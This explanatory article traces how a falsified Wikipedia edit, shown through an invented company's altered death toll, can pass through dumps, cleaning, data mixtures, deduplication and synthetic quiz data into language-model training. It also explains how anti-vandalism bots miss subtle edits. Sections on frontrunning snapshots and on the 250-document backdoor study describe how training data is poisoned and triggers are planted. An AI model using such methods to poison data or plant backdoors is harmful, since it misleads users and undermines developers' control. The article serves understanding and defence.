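# Manipulation of Wikipedia and Other Reference Sources Used to Train Language Models

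## How an edit to Wikipedia becomes training text

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It opened in January 2001 and is funded by donations and hosted by the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation. At its 25th anniversary in January 2026, it had over 65 million articles in more than 300 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia marks 25 years with new global tech partnerships*. The Pew Research Center noted for the same anniversary that Wikipedia is also a standard source of text for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nearly every open training corpus in circulation includes Wikipedia, according to *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* by Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service.

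Companies, governments and organised groups of editors have altered articles to suit themselves for most of Wikipedia's history, at first to influence human readers. Now that language models learn from the same text, a change to an article can also reach people who never open it. In an invented example, a manufacturer called Corbel Dyeworks has an article on English Wikipedia. One sentence states that a fire at the company's plant in 1987 killed fourteen workers, and a footnote cites a newspaper report. An employee changes "fourteen" to "four", writes "fixed typo" in the summary box and saves the edit.

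### From the save button to the page history

On most pages, such a change goes live immediately, without prior approval. The software saves the new version of the page, called a revision, along with the time and the account name. It also keeps the older revisions. Anyone can open the page history, which lists every revision, and compare any two side by side. For this edit, the comparison would show one word replaced by another.

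A volunteer who notices the change can revert it, which means restoring the earlier text. The revert is itself a new revision, so the history then holds both the false number and its removal. If the employee puts "four" back, the two are supposed to take the dispute to the article's talk page, where editors discuss its content, and they often do. If they keep undoing each other's edits instead, an administrator may step in. English Wikipedia has roughly 800 administrators, volunteers whom the community trusts to block accounts, protect pages from editing and delete articles. Their powers cover conduct and access, so the editors still have to settle from sources how many people died in the fire.

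The edit changes only one language edition of Wikipedia. Each edition has its own articles, editors, administrators and rules, so a French article on Corbel might still give the right number or not mention the fire at all. The editions also vary widely in size. English has 7.6 million articles and French has 2.87 million, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's May 2026 data. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (Škorić and Palma, 2026) reports 97,437 pages in the Bosnian edition. Smaller editions will usually have fewer people checking for altered text.

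Volunteers also edit Wikidata, a database that stores facts, such as a person's date of birth, as separate machine-readable entries. Wikipedia articles link to Wikidata items (the one for the dancer Josephine Baker is Q151972), and the Foundation publishes Wikidata's contents as separate files.

### The rules, and who applies them

Three policies govern what an article may contain. The neutrality policy requires editors to represent all the significant views in reliable sources and give each space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check statements against a published source. The ban on original research excludes editors' own conclusions. A guideline on conflicts of interest also strongly discourages people from editing articles about their employers or clients, and Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose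 who pays them.

The Corbel employee has broken several of these rules. The newspaper in the footnote reported fourteen deaths, so the new number fails verification, and the employee has a conflict of interest. But the rules work only if another editor sees the change, doubts it, and finds a newspaper from 1987. The misleading summary makes editors less likely to see or doubt the change, and the age of the source makes it tedious to find.

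The employee could also have made gentler edits that falsified nothing, such as moving the mention of the fire from the opening paragraph to the end of a long section on the company's history, or adding three paragraphs on Corbel's charitable work. The neutrality policy covers both, since it counts placement and quantity of text as ways of giving something undue weight. But while a volunteer can disprove a false number with one citation, a complaint about proportion starts an argument between people whose judgement differs, which the more patient side may win.

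### The snapshot

An edit that nobody notices is still on the page when the Wikimedia Foundation makes its next snapshot, some days or weeks later. A snapshot, also called a dump, is a dated copy of all the pages. The Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* describes the main files as a complete copy of every public Wikimedia site, in wikitext (the markup that editors type) with metadata attached. The Foundation issues them monthly. Dataset builders could scrape the live pages instead, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ready-made file is simpler for them and spares the site from repeated scraping. NVIDIA's documentation page *Wikipedia* describes a tool that automatically finds the right file for a language and date, downloads it, splits it into articles and strips out the markup.

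A snapshot does not change after publication. If a volunteer restores "fourteen" the day after the snapshot is taken, that corrects the live article, but everyone who downloads the snapshot still gets the error.

Builders also tend to keep only one revision of each page. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text whose builders downloaded the March 2025 dumps of the English-language Wikimedia sites and used the most recent version of each page. For Corbel, this discards the edit history, which would make a reader suspicious because it shows that the number stood at fourteen for years until an account with few other edits changed it last week.

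### The cleaning

Wikitext is full of brackets, tags and codes that dataset builders do not want a model to imitate, so they convert it to plain prose. Škorić and Palma describe this conversion in unusual detail for seven South Slavic languages, starting from the dumps of April 1, 2026. They drop redirects, administrative pages, and anything shorter than 80 characters. They then delete each article's footnotes, including their text, along with the "References" section, the images, and the hidden comments that editors left for one another in the source text. They reduce links to their visible words and tables to the text in their cells. They also remove nearly all templates, which are reusable blocks of code that editors insert in double braces.

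Much of what warns a human reader is in those parts. Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags and the banners that announce a dispute over an article's neutrality are templates, and the summary box at the side of an article usually is too. If a sceptical editor had tagged the Corbel sentence as doubtful, added a hidden note asking others not to change the number without discussion, and left the correct figure in the summary box, this cleaning would leave only a plain statement that a fire in 1987 killed four workers.

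The last stage of the pipeline is a quality filter. Škorić and Palma compare the openings of articles in the same category and remove those that are too similar, in order to exclude pages that software has generated from databases. An ordinary article with one false word in it would still pass, so this filter would not help in the Corbel case.

Pipelines differ in what they throw away. The dumps that Kandpal and colleagues used include talk pages, so an argument about the death toll might survive, though in a separate document from the article. Wikimedia Enterprise complains that the usual flattening removes the references and the author and date of the latest revision. It offers a free dataset of the English and French editions that keeps them, so a builder who uses it can trace a sentence to an exact revision. The company says most builders still download wikitext and flatten it with their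 own scripts.

### Next-word training

The cleaned article joins the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Pretraining consists of predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software compares this with the token that does follow, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same token becomes a little more probable next time. In symbols, for a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training reduces the sum

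−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

If the model gives "four" a probability of 5% after "the fire in 1987 killed", the loss for that word (the negative natural logarithm of its probability) is about 3.0. At 50%, the loss is about 0.7. Training on the altered article reduces this loss by raising the probability of "four", whether or not the sentence is true.

The corpus may also contain texts that contradict the edit, such as old newspaper reports of the fire and earlier copies of the Wikipedia article, since many websites republish Wikipedia's text and general web crawls collect it. The edit's effect on the model depends on how often each version occurs and how heavily the corpus's builders weight its source. They often give Wikipedia more weight than its size would suggest.

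Earlier copies of Wikipedia articles can strongly affect what a model learns. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's wording various models predicted best. Models trained on the Pile collection best predicted the wording of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia dump in that collection. The RedPajama models best predicted wording from around mid-2019, although their training data included a dump from 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data that matched the study's articles were versions from before 2023. Most had come from web crawls, and the software meant to remove duplicates had missed them.

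A false number that gets into only one snapshot may have to compete with years of correct copies. If it stays in the article for years, it also gets into the crawls and keeps appearing in new corpora after volunteers have fixed the article. Cheng and colleagues chose the most edited pages on the site, and an obscure page like Corbel's probably has fewer stray copies, correct or false.

### Two routes to a chatbot's answer

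A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, so a volunteer who corrects the Corbel article doesn't change a model that has already learned from the altered version. The error can persist until the developer trains the model again on better text. Full retraining is expensive, so developers sometimes continue training an existing model on newer material, but that may not correct the error. *Carpe Diem* (2023) trained models further on successive monthly Wikipedia snapshots and then tested them on facts that had changed between snapshots. For changed numbers and dates, the share of exactly correct answers stayed close to zero. Today's models are far stronger, so the result is more a warning than a measure of how they perform, but a death toll is the kind of fact it concerns.

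Chatbots also answer by retrieval, in which software looks up web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Correcting a page then corrects the answer. Wikimedia Enterprise advises its customers that a snapshot is usually fine for pretraining, but that anything that answers users' questions should draw on its live services, one of which returns the latest revision of any article. Some systems use stored copies, which lag a little. The bulk download described in Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the advantages of using the Snapshot API* refreshes at the end of each day, so a chatbot relying on it could repeat "four" for some hours after the page is corrected.

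With retrieval, a false statement can appear in answers within moments of the edit, without a training run. It usually stops appearing once the page is corrected. So if a chatbot answers "four" when the live article has had "fourteen" for months, the current article is not the source, and the mistake more likely came from training or another website.

### Crude edits and subtle edits

The employee made a small, plausible change, whereas someone with a grudge against Corbel might have replaced the whole article with an insult. Either edit can end up in a training corpus, but the two would have to stay on the page for very different lengths of time.

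The insult is a crude edit, obvious to any reader and to much of the software that patrols the site. Volunteers and their programs revert vandalism, meaning edits made to damage a page, within a few minutes on average, according to Carlini and colleagues. Such an edit, made at a random moment, will almost never reach a snapshot. An insult that stands for five of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month has about one chance in 8,600 of being on the page when the monthly copy is made. A vandal who knows when the page will be copied can make the edit just beforehand, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The edit then needs to last only until the page is copied, and even a prompt revert afterwards doesn't remove it from the snapshot.

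A subtle edit needs no such timing, because it is meant to last for years by resembling the thousands of harmless corrections around it. *WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found that even on scientific articles, where accuracy matters a great deal, the volume of routine edits obscures the revisions that change the content, and it describes a system that uses a language model to pick those revisions out. If "four" stays in the Corbel article for three years, it will be in some 36 monthly snapshots and in any web crawls that capture the article during that time. Faster reverting does little against such an edit, because nobody has yet noticed that it needs reverting.

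## Why a small encyclopedia counts for so much in training

Without markup, English Wikipedia contains three to four billion tokens. The largest open training runs now use trillions, so if size alone determined influence, the altered sentence about Corbel's fire would have almost no effect. Developers have traditionally compensated by training on Wikipedia several times and on most web pages at most once. An article's contents can also reach a model indirectly, through copies on other websites or quiz questions that another model has written from the article. The best-documented recent training recipe no longer repeats Wikipedia and now includes such quiz questions.

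### Counting the passes

For each source in a corpus, the builders choose a mixture weight, the share of the training text that comes from that source. A full pass over a source is an epoch. The number of epochs is

e = wT / N

where w is the mixture weight, T the total number of training tokens and N the number of tokens in the source. The product wT is the amount of text that the training software draws from the source, and dividing it by N gives the number of times each token comes up on average. If a source holds 2 billion tokens and the software draws 6 billion from it, that number is three.

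OpenAI published all of these quantities for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Training used 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia held 3 billion tokens and had a weight of 3%, and OpenAI reported 3.4 epochs. The formula gives 0.03 × 300 / 3 = 3.0, and rounding in the published weight and size can explain the difference. The largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After filtering, it held 410 billion tokens and had a weight of 60%, which gives 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 epochs, so more than half of it was never used.

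GPT-3's training therefore used a sentence from Wikipedia seven to eight times as often as a sentence from the filtered crawl. The difference was larger for an ordinary web page, because OpenAI had cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes before training.

OpenAI sampled more often from sources it judged to be higher quality, and accepted a little overfitting in return, meaning that the model memorises particular passages rather than learning more general patterns. This is a drawback for the developer, but it would help anyone who wants a model to learn one false number.

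The Pile, an open text collection from 2020, and Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, also used Wikipedia more than twice over and ordinary web text about once.

### The weight in recent recipes

The formula also shows why this practice was hard to keep up. Since 2020, T has grown about twentyfold or more in large runs, while N has hardly changed. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training stage of the model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its copy of Wikipedia, together with the much smaller Wikibooks, held 3.69 billion. Giving that text the 3% share it had in GPT-3 would have required 48 passes. The institute tries not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times, because further repeats add less and less. Even seven passes would have raised the share to only 0.4%.

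The researchers gave Wikipedia a tenth of that. The software drew 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which was 0.04% of the total and equal to 0.68 epochs. Only about 4.2 million of the 6.7 million available documents contributed text, so an altered article had roughly a one in three chance of being absent from this stage. Wikipedia's share of the mixture was almost the same as its share of the available text, so it got no extra weight for quality. The researchers reasoned that a good but small source has too few tokens to change a model during the main stage and belongs in midtraining, a shorter, later stage that uses more selective data.

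The researchers repeated other sources instead. Web pages with mathematical content appeared about 4.5 times on average. For the rest of the web crawl, the researchers sorted pages by topic, scored their quality, and repeated the best ones up to seven times while discarding the worst. A highly rated web page could therefore appear ten times as often as an average Wikipedia article.

Wikipedia still makes up a large share of the training data for some small research models. It accounts for 6.0% of the corpus in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a high share because the corpus contains only 60 billion tokens. But the largest of the models, with 2.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 50 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over the corpus, including Wikipedia.

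| Training run | Total tokens | Tokens in Wikipedia | Wikipedia's weight | Epochs, Wikipedia | Epochs, web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 5.93 trillion | 3.69 billion, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.55 on average, up to 7 |
| Largest model in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 50 billion | 3.62 billion | 6.0% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

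Some evidence suggests that developers lose little by giving Wikipedia a low weight. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, trained its small model SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens, and web text made up 85% of the first stage, according to its *SmolLM3* (2025). The team tried adding Wikipedia, Wikibooks, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site to its English web data. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that this had no effect on performance and that the team kept the additions only for diversity. The company's public summary of the training data, written to European Union guidelines, lists "Wikipedia data" among minor additions. Still, a model's average score on general tests is a poor guide to whether it has learned a particular fact from a particular article.

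NVIDIA, the chip maker, has kept a more prominent place for Wikipedia in its open Nemotron models. It trains them first on varied text and later on mainly high-quality text, and both *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) give Wikipedia as the example of high-quality text. The much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used an adapted version of the same mixtures and switched to the high-quality one after about 15 trillion of its 20 trillion training tokens.

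Developers think a source's effect depends on when it appears in training as well as on the number of epochs. Hugging Face saved its best programming data for the later stages of SmolLM3's training so that it would have the most impact. If that reasoning is right, an altered article in the last quarter of a run could affect the finished model more than one that appeared the same number of times earlier.

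Wikipedia is still valuable token for token. *Olmix* (2026) describes an automated search that trains many small models on different data mixtures and uses the results to predict the best one. Wikipedia made up 0.16% of the available text. One version of the search raised its share to 1.77%, and a version that used less compute raised it to 1.17%. In a training run as long as Olmo 3's, with the same copy of Wikipedia, a 1.77% share would require 28 passes over that copy, so a large developer could hardly adopt it.

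For many important models, nobody outside the company can make these calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the mixture weights of their current models. Models that anyone can download are often no better documented. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, pointed out that the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 3 and of Mixtral was not public and that very little was known about how it had been made. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) copied the architecture and training schedule of an NVIDIA test run but had to use a different data mixture because the exact weights were unavailable. Wikipedia's direct weight has fallen sharply in the one large recipe with full figures, but it is unknown for the most widely used chatbots.

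### Filters that use Wikipedia as a yardstick

Most web pages must pass a quality filter before they enter a corpus, and Wikipedia has influenced what those filters let through. OpenAI kept pages from Common Crawl based on their similarity to a set of high-quality reference texts. For the first LLaMA model, Meta's researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages. They discarded pages that did not look like the cited ones.

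A single edit, such as changing "fourteen" to "four", has almost no effect on such a filter, because the classifier learns from a very large number of pages and responds to their vocabulary and style. But the filter favours any page that sounds like a reference work. A copy of the altered Corbel article would pass easily, and a company history by Corbel's publicists in the same sober tone might too.

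Some newer filters for training data no longer use Wikipedia as the standard for good text. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text came from collections of chatbot conversations and instructions and from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, while the examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages. Most of the datasets behind SmolLM3 use classifiers to select "highly educational" text, and Wikipedia articles would probably still score well on that test.

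Pages that Wikipedia cites can also become training text. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a source called "Wikiref" makes up 7.4% of the corpus, more than Wikipedia does. The name probably refers to pages cited in Wikipedia's footnotes. If so, an editor who cites a promotional page may be adding it to a training corpus as well as showing it to readers.

### Copies on other websites

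Old copies of an article, from mirror sites or earlier crawls, can influence a model more than a newer dump does, as they did in the RedPajama models. How much these copies protect a model from a recent false edit depends on deduplication, the removal of repeated text.

The Olmo 3 pipeline removes repeats in three steps. The first deletes exact copies, which reduced the web crawl from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. This step would miss a mirror site with its own menu and footer, because the text is not identical, so the second step looks for near-copies. It gives each document a short fingerprint, which is similar for documents that share most of their phrases. It then groups the matches and keeps only the most recently crawled document in each group, which left 9.8 billion documents. The third step finds repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about the length of a short paragraph,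 and removes most of the repeats.

Two versions of the Corbel article that differ in one word would count as near-copies, and the rule about dates would determine which number the model learns. If the crawler visits the live article just after the employee's edit, the new version with "four" replaces years of copies with "fourteen", so the old copies no longer protect against the edit. The false version can also be kept after volunteers correct the article in May, if the crawler finds an outdated mirror in June. Near-copies could sometimes both survive, because the software divided the crawl into 32 parts and looked for matches only within each part.

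Whichever copy remains then gets a quality score like any other web page. If it scores near the top for its topic, the model may train on it up to seven times, compared with an average of 0.68 times for the same article in the separate Wikipedia file. The web copy may also be more recent. Olmo 3's Wikipedia file dates from March 2023, while its web crawl runs to the end of 2024, so a false number that an editor added in the summer of 2023 could enter only through the crawl.

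### Quiz questions written from articles

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that a language model has written for training. Much of it is based on human writing, and Wikipedia is a convenient source. In Olmo 3's midtraining stage, 3.0 billion of the 100 billion tokens came from a set called Wiki-to-RCQA, which the researchers made by having a language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The set contributed more tokens than Wikipedia and Wikibooks did in the main stage, and its share of midtraining was about 70 times their share of the main mixture. In a shorter test, it raised scores on a group of question-answering tasks by nearly two points over training on web text alone.

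NVIDIA built a dataset aimed more directly at facts. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it extracted informative statements from Finewiki, a cleaned-up copy of Wikipedia. A language model then used each statement and its surrounding text to write a short-answer or multiple-choice question. To test the questions, NVIDIA added them during the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%.

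This large gain contrasts with Hugging Face's finding that adding Wikipedia made no difference, but the two teams measured different things. A quiz about facts is the more relevant test here. The gain suggests that restating an article's facts as questions helps a model retrieve them.

The same could happen with a false fact. From the altered Corbel article, the software could take the sentence about the fire and produce a question on how many workers the fire killed, with "four" as the answer. Neither of the two steps NVIDIA describes checks the statement against a second source. The question would also keep circulating after volunteers had corrected the article, because the developers release these sets for others to use and a new Wikipedia snapshot does not update them.

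Wikidata has a similar use. Nemotron 3 Ultra's later training included web-search exercises. NVIDIA built them by starting from a well-connected Wikidata item and following four to eight links from fact to fact. The model learned from another model's attempts to find the answers with a search engine. A false entry on one of those links could produce a question with a false premise, though the search results might expose the error.

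### Learning which sources to rely on

Some training documents carry a label that shows where they come from, such as a web address. Such a label can help a model predict text because it indicates what sort of text will follow. In a 2024 study of how much knowledge a model can store, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk text. The junk greatly reduced the number of biographical facts that the models retained. When the researchers put a source name at the start of each biography, the models recovered much of the loss because they learned, without instruction, to retain the text under that name.

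If the same thing happens with real data, a false sentence under Wikipedia's name would benefit from the accuracy of the other articles. But the biographies in the experiment did not contradict anything else in the training text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would prefer a false statement labelled as Wikipedia's to a correct one from an unlabelled page.

Builders often remove web addresses from training text, but a Wikipedia article is easy to recognise without one because it opens by defining its subject and keeps an even tone. These cues may be getting weaker, as some researchers now have models rewrite ordinary web pages to sound like Wikipedia. *KYS-Configs*, a set of files released with a study of rewriting, includes instructions for doing this. Volunteers have not checked the rewritten text for accuracy, even though it reads like an encyclopedia.

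### Languages with little other text

Wikipedia is a small share of all writing in English. In the text available for Olmo 3, about one token in 2,500 came from Wikipedia or Wikibooks. But in a language with 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 80 million tokens of other usable text, Wikipedia would be a fifth of the total. If a developer wanted a billion tokens of that language in its corpus, the formula would give ten passes over every page, even with no special preference for Wikipedia.

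Developers face a milder form of this problem even in widely spoken languages. Hugging Face had 5.1 trillion tokens of English web text for SmolLM3, but only 628 billion for French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese combined. It chose 12% non-English text and noted that a much higher share would have meant more repetition.

Wikipedia is also the obvious source for a clean sample of a language, because it has editions in hundreds of languages, all in the same format. Hugging Face's playbook uses 100 Wikipedia articles in each of several languages to compare how efficiently different models split text into tokens.

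Not every model is exposed to this. Olmo 3's web pipeline keeps only documents that its software identifies as English, so an edit to the Bosnian edition would not reach the model that way. When a developer does include a small language, an altered article makes up a larger share of the text in that language, and there are usually fewer volunteers to notice the change.

### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

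Researchers long assumed that the success of data poisoning, the placing of text in training data to change what a model learns, depended on the attacker's share of the corpus. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

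The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise write normally.

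To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

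Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true when they taught chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold in these fine-tuning experiments had little effect on success.

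The 250 documents would make up about one in 30,000 of English Wikipedia's articles, far below the 6.5% of Wikipedia's text that Carlini and colleagues estimated a well-timed attacker could alter. But the experiment does not show that such an attack on a chatbot would work. When the researchers kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They studied only simple behaviours, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. A page containing hundreds of random tokens is also the kind of vandalism that volunteers revert within minutes.

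### Why a disputed fact is harder to change

Planting a trigger is also a different task from changing what a model gives as the death toll at Corbel. The loss function from the previous section makes the difference clear. Suppose that during training the model comes to the words "the fire killed" A times with "four" as the next word, and B times with "fourteen". If p is the probability it gives to "four", and it gives the rest to "fourteen", the total loss on those words is

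−A log p − B log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = A / (A + B). The model does best by matching the proportions in its training text.

A trigger phrase is a string that only the attacker uses, so B is zero and the best value of p is 1, however much other text the corpus contains. The phrase only has to appear often enough for the model to learn the pattern, which helps to explain why the number of documents the attacker needs stays about the same as the corpus grows. Other people's documents about a real event count towards B, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them.

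The epochs from the table can be used to estimate A and B. Suppose the Wikipedia article has the false number and five web pages, such as archived newspaper reports, have the right one. With GPT-3's figures, A is 3.4 and B is 5 × 0.44 = 2.2, so the model would give "four" a probability of 61%. With Olmo 3's averages, A is 0.68 and B is 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, so the probability falls to 20%. Adding three quiz questions based on the altered article, each used once in training, would raise it to 57%.

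Real models generalise across different wordings rather than counting like this, and they may weight some sources more heavily than others, so the percentages only indicate the direction of each effect. They do show that a false edit has less effect when more has been written about the subject elsewhere. If 5,000 web pages gave the correct number, the false version in Wikipedia would get a probability of about 0.02%. If none did, the altered article would be the model's only evidence, and the false number would be almost as easy to plant as a trigger. An obscure company like Corbel is much closer to the second case than a famous one.

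## How crude vandalism is caught, and what survives

For an obscure company like Corbel, a lot therefore depends on whether anyone checks the article. English Wikipedia has several layers of automatic and human checks. Together they are good at removing insults, but most of them would not flag an employee's edit that changes "fourteen" to "four".

### Filters that can refuse an edit

When someone tries to save an edit, the software checks it against rules called edit filters, which experienced volunteers write. One filter might cover new accounts that delete most of a page, and another might cover a phrase that a vandal has been pasting into dozens of articles. A filter can log a matching edit, tag it in the page history, show the editor a warning, or refuse to save it. If it refuses, the editor sees a notice and can report a mistake. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of German research notes on the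 subject, lists 155 people with the right to manage filters on English Wikipedia and four on the Catalan edition.

An edit that a filter refuses never becomes a revision, so no snapshot can contain it. All the later layers deal with text that is already stored. But because filters can refuse edits, they have to be narrow. A filter for obscene words might catch the insult, but no filter would catch "four", because a rule against replacing one number with another would also stop thousands of people from updating populations and correcting dates.

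### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG then scores the edit, usually in under a second. If the score is high enough, the bot reverts the edit, which can take ten seconds or more. Volunteers built the bot in 2010, and it had made over five million edits by June 2018, according to messages on its user page, *User:ClueBot NG*.

Earlier anti-vandalism bots relied on lists of bad words and a few simple rules, and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG learns from examples instead. Its developers started with about 60,000 edits that people had labelled as vandalism or constructive, according to *This machine kills trolls*, a 2014 article in The Verge.

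The software first scores individual words. For each word, it counts how many vandalism edits and how many constructive edits in the collection added it. If 95 vandalism edits and 5 constructive ones added "stupid", that word counts heavily against a new edit. Words that vandals seldom use count in the edit's favour. The software scores two-word phrases the same way.

These results go into a neural network along with other statistics about the edit, roughly 300 inputs in all, and the network outputs a score between 0 and 1. It learns which combinations of inputs are typical of vandalism, so a rude word alone may not give an edit a high score, and an edit can score high even if its words are unfamiliar.

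The bot then needs a threshold above which it reverts. The maintainers choose α, the largest share of constructive edits that they will allow the bot to revert by mistake, and the software finds the lowest threshold t that satisfies

P(score > t | constructive edit) ≤ α.

For this calculation, the bot uses edits that at least two people have reviewed and that were not used to train the network. During a trial in November 2010, α was 0.25%. One of the developers wrote on the approval page, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), that this was generally considered acceptable in exchange for removing over half of vandalism. The maintainers later lowered α to 0.1%. According to an estimate on the bot's user page, this reduced the share of vandalism it catches from about 55% to about 40%.

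Even above the threshold, the bot does not revert edits by people on a list of trusted users, or by people who have made many edits and received few warnings. It also reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, except on a special list of pages. If a vandal puts the insult back an hour later, a human editor usually has to remove it.

### Why the bot leaves so much to people

A bot that misses 60% of vandalism may still be well tuned, because most edits are constructive and even a small error rate among them produces many wrong reverts. A comment in Slashdot's *Competition Produces Vandalism Detection For Wikis* cites a research collection of 32,452 edits, of which 2,391, or 7.4%, were vandalism. At that rate, 100,000 edits would include 7,400 acts of vandalism and 92,600 constructive edits. The table applies the bot's two settings to these edits, along with a hypothetical setting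 that catches 90% of vandalism but also reverts 10% of constructive edits.

| Setting | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left | Constructive edits reverted | Share of reverts that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1%, catches 40% | 2,960 | 4,440 | 93 | 3% |
| α = 0.25%, catches 55% | 4,070 | 3,330 | 232 | 5% |
| α = 10%, catches 90% (imaginary) | 6,660 | 740 | 9,260 | 58% |

The bold setting would classify 90% of all edits correctly, yet most of its reverts would be mistakes. A bot that reverted nothing would classify 92.6% correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, so the maintainers have good reason to cap false positives instead. Because trusted and experienced users are exempt, the bot makes fewer mistakes than the table suggests, but it also misses slightly more vandalism.

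Editors remove much of what the bot leaves, but more slowly. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), by Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, used four periods in early 2011 when ClueBot NG was down for days or weeks as a natural experiment. The time taken to revert edits almost doubled. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages but eventually got to the rest, so the bot mainly made reverts faster.

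None of this helps detect the false number at Corbel. Tummalapenta (2012) called edits without the usual signs "elusive vandalism" and proposed testing whether the added words fit the other words in the article. That test might expose a footballer's name in an article about a dye factory, but "four" and "fourteen" fit the sentence about the fire equally well.

### Scores that predict a revert

ClueBot NG covers only English. For the other editions, the Wikimedia Foundation has supported models that estimate how likely editors are to revert a given edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one that covers 47 languages, compared with 28 for the Foundation's older system, ORES.

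The software compares the page before and after the edit and sorts the differences into added, removed and changed sentences. Small language models score each kind of difference, and another scores the page title, since some subjects attract more vandalism. A final classifier combines these scores with facts about the edit and the editor. The researchers trained the system on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about 1.08 million edits from the following week. Editors had reverted 7% of the test edits.

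They measured accuracy as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reverted edit a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that stood. Random guessing would score 0.50. The new model scored 0.88 and ORES scored 0.84, while a rule that flags every edit made without logging in scored 0.75. The researchers also calculated that to find three-quarters of the edits that deserve a revert, volunteers using the new model would have to check a list in which only 28% of the edits were bad, up from 22% with ORES.

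The model is accurate partly because it treats people unequally. Editors reverted edits by anonymous users (those not logged in) 7.93 times as often as edits by registered users. ORES flagged anonymous edits 20.02 times as often, and the new model 9.54 times as often. When the researchers withheld information about the user from the new model, the ratio fell to 3.08, but accuracy fell to 0.84, no better than ORES. They chose the more accurate version.

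These figures do not cover new registered accounts, although earlier research had found ORES biased against them too. The cost is more than hurt feelings, because earlier work also linked Wikipedia's automated rejections to its difficulty in keeping newcomers. The bias also has a less obvious effect on manipulation. An outsider who corrects Corbel's death toll without logging in starts with a worse score than a company employee who falsifies it from an established account. (People who edit without logging in now get temporary accounts, which the study predates.)

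The training labels are also flawed because the model learns from what editors reverted, so a falsehood that nobody noticed counts as an acceptable edit. If earlier employees reduced death tolls in other companies' articles without being caught, the model would learn to treat such changes as normal. The researchers also left out edits that create new pages, and the text features provide no information about the 44% of edits that change only other content, such as references, images or tables.

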